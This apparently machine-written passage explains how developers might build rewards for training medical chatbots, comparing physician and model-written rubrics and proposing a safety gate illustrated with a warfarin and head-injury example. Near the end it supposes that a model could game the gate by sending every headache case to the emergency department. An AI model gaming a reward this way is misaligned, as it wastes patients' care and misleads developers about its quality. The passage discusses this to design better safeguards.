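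| HealthBench, hard questions | 5.2 | 21.2 | 22.9 |
| Medical reasoning | 39.2 | 39.2 | 46.1 |
| Safety and ethics | 66.1 | 85.3 | 81.7 |

The physicians' edits raised scores on three of these tests compared with the unedited drafts, but lowered the score for safety and ethics. The study gives no margins of error for these scores, so the smaller differences may be noise. The comparison also understates what physicians contributed, because GPT-5.1 wrote its drafts after seeing which answer the physicians preferred. The physicians' work cost about $15,000 in total, or just over $2 per question.

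Some tests of model-written rubrics can hardly detect an expert's contribution. *Baichuan-M2* (2025) reports that a model's rubrics were 92.7% consistent with experts' rubrics in 100 cases. But the experts had selected their criteria from a list generated by the developers' own system, so they could not add anything it lacked. Two criteria also counted as consistent if they concerned the same general dimension. By that standard, "mentions drug interactions" could match "warns against ibuprofen with warfarin", although only the second would catch an answer that left out this dangerous combination.

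So the result on two of three models is good evidence that experts aren't needed to teach a small model the basics, but weak evidence that they add little beyond that. A better test would train a strong model on each kind of rubric, then have independent physicians compare the answers without seeing either rubric and flag anything dangerous in them.

### A reward for one medical question

The methods have different weaknesses, so combining them makes sense. Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "My mother is 78 and takes warfarin. She fell and hit her head this morning but feels fine. Can I give her ibuprofen for the headache?" Warfarin raises the risk of bleeding, including bleeding inside the skull that may cause no symptoms at first, and ibuprofen raises it further.

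The developer first shows several physicians a range of answers and asks what is wrong with each. Their explanations should produce two essential criteria: the answer must tell the family to get urgent medical help, and it must not recommend ibuprofen. The instructions for writing rubrics in *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) also require a check that a dangerous recommendation is absent whenever a decision is critical for safety. *ExecRubrics* (2026) notes that raters may interpret vague criteria differently or fall back on a general impression, so the wording needs to be this specific.

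These criteria act as a gate, G, which is 1 if the answer meets both and 0 otherwise. Bansal and colleagues also multiplied part of their reward by gates, but a rewrite that failed those gates completely still kept 20% of its credit for what the search found. Keeping some credit is reasonable for a clumsy search query, but a dangerous medical answer should receive none.

Physicians then compare pairs of answers that pass the gate, and a reward model learns a score, r, from their choices. To give the score a fixed reference point, they also compare answers with one that a panel considers just acceptable, whose score is r₀. The reward is the gate multiplied by the predicted chance that a physician would prefer the answer to this reference:

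reward = G × 1 / (1 + e^−(r − r₀))

The table shows three invented answers, with r₀ set to 0.

| Answer | r | Gate | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm and thorough, but suggests ibuprofen with food | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Brief, says to go to the emergency department and avoid ibuprofen | 0.5 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Gives the same advice and explains why feeling fine isn't reassuring | 1.2 | 1 | 0.77 |

Without the gate, the dangerous answer would have earned 0.88, the highest reward of the three.

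Physicians can't read every answer during training, so a judge model has to apply the gate, and the developer needs to know how often it misses a danger. To measure this, three physicians can independently label a set of test answers. If each misses 20% of dangers and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss the same danger only 0.8% of the time. But if each also wrongly flags 5% of safe answers, at least one of them will flag about 14% of safe answers, so a single flag should lead to a discussion rather than an automatic fail. If the judge then catches all of 300 dangerous answers, its true miss rate on similar answers is probably below 1%. The developer has to repeat this test as training changes the model's answers.

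The developer should also keep every physician's vote and reasons, not just the majority's choice. Borgohain and Mariathas argue for keeping all the labels because a model's label that differs from the majority's may match the minority's. If the physicians split because the question leaves out how hard the fall was, the developer can add that detail or reward answers that include both a question about it and advice to get care immediately.

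The last step is to follow up some of the people who ask such questions, with their consent. A model could pass this gate every time by sending everyone with a headache to the emergency department. The follow-up should therefore count unnecessary visits as well as missed bleeds, and include questions where the right advice is to stay at home.

The evidence for these steps is uneven.

| Step | Evidence |
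|---|---|
| Question experts about particular answers | Interviews recover steps that surgeons leave out, and a rubric based on experts' explanations improved search slightly |
| Make safety criteria a gate | Yu and colleagues reported modest gains from a reward with a similar rule, but did not test patient safety |
| Learn from expert comparisons | Programs can learn experts' choices, but the surgical studies don't show that choosing works better than scoring |
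| Use several raters | Strong evidence that averaging reduces random error |
| Keep the disagreement | A reasonable argument, but no test of it as a way to improve a medical reward |
| Check later outcomes | Surgical scores predict some complications, but there is no comparable evidence for rewards based on medical answers |

No study described here tests the whole combination. A developer could test it by training one model with every part and others with one part removed, then having physicians who didn't help build the reward examine the answers. The version without the gate would be the most informative, because it would show how often the reward model scores a dangerous answer above a safe one.
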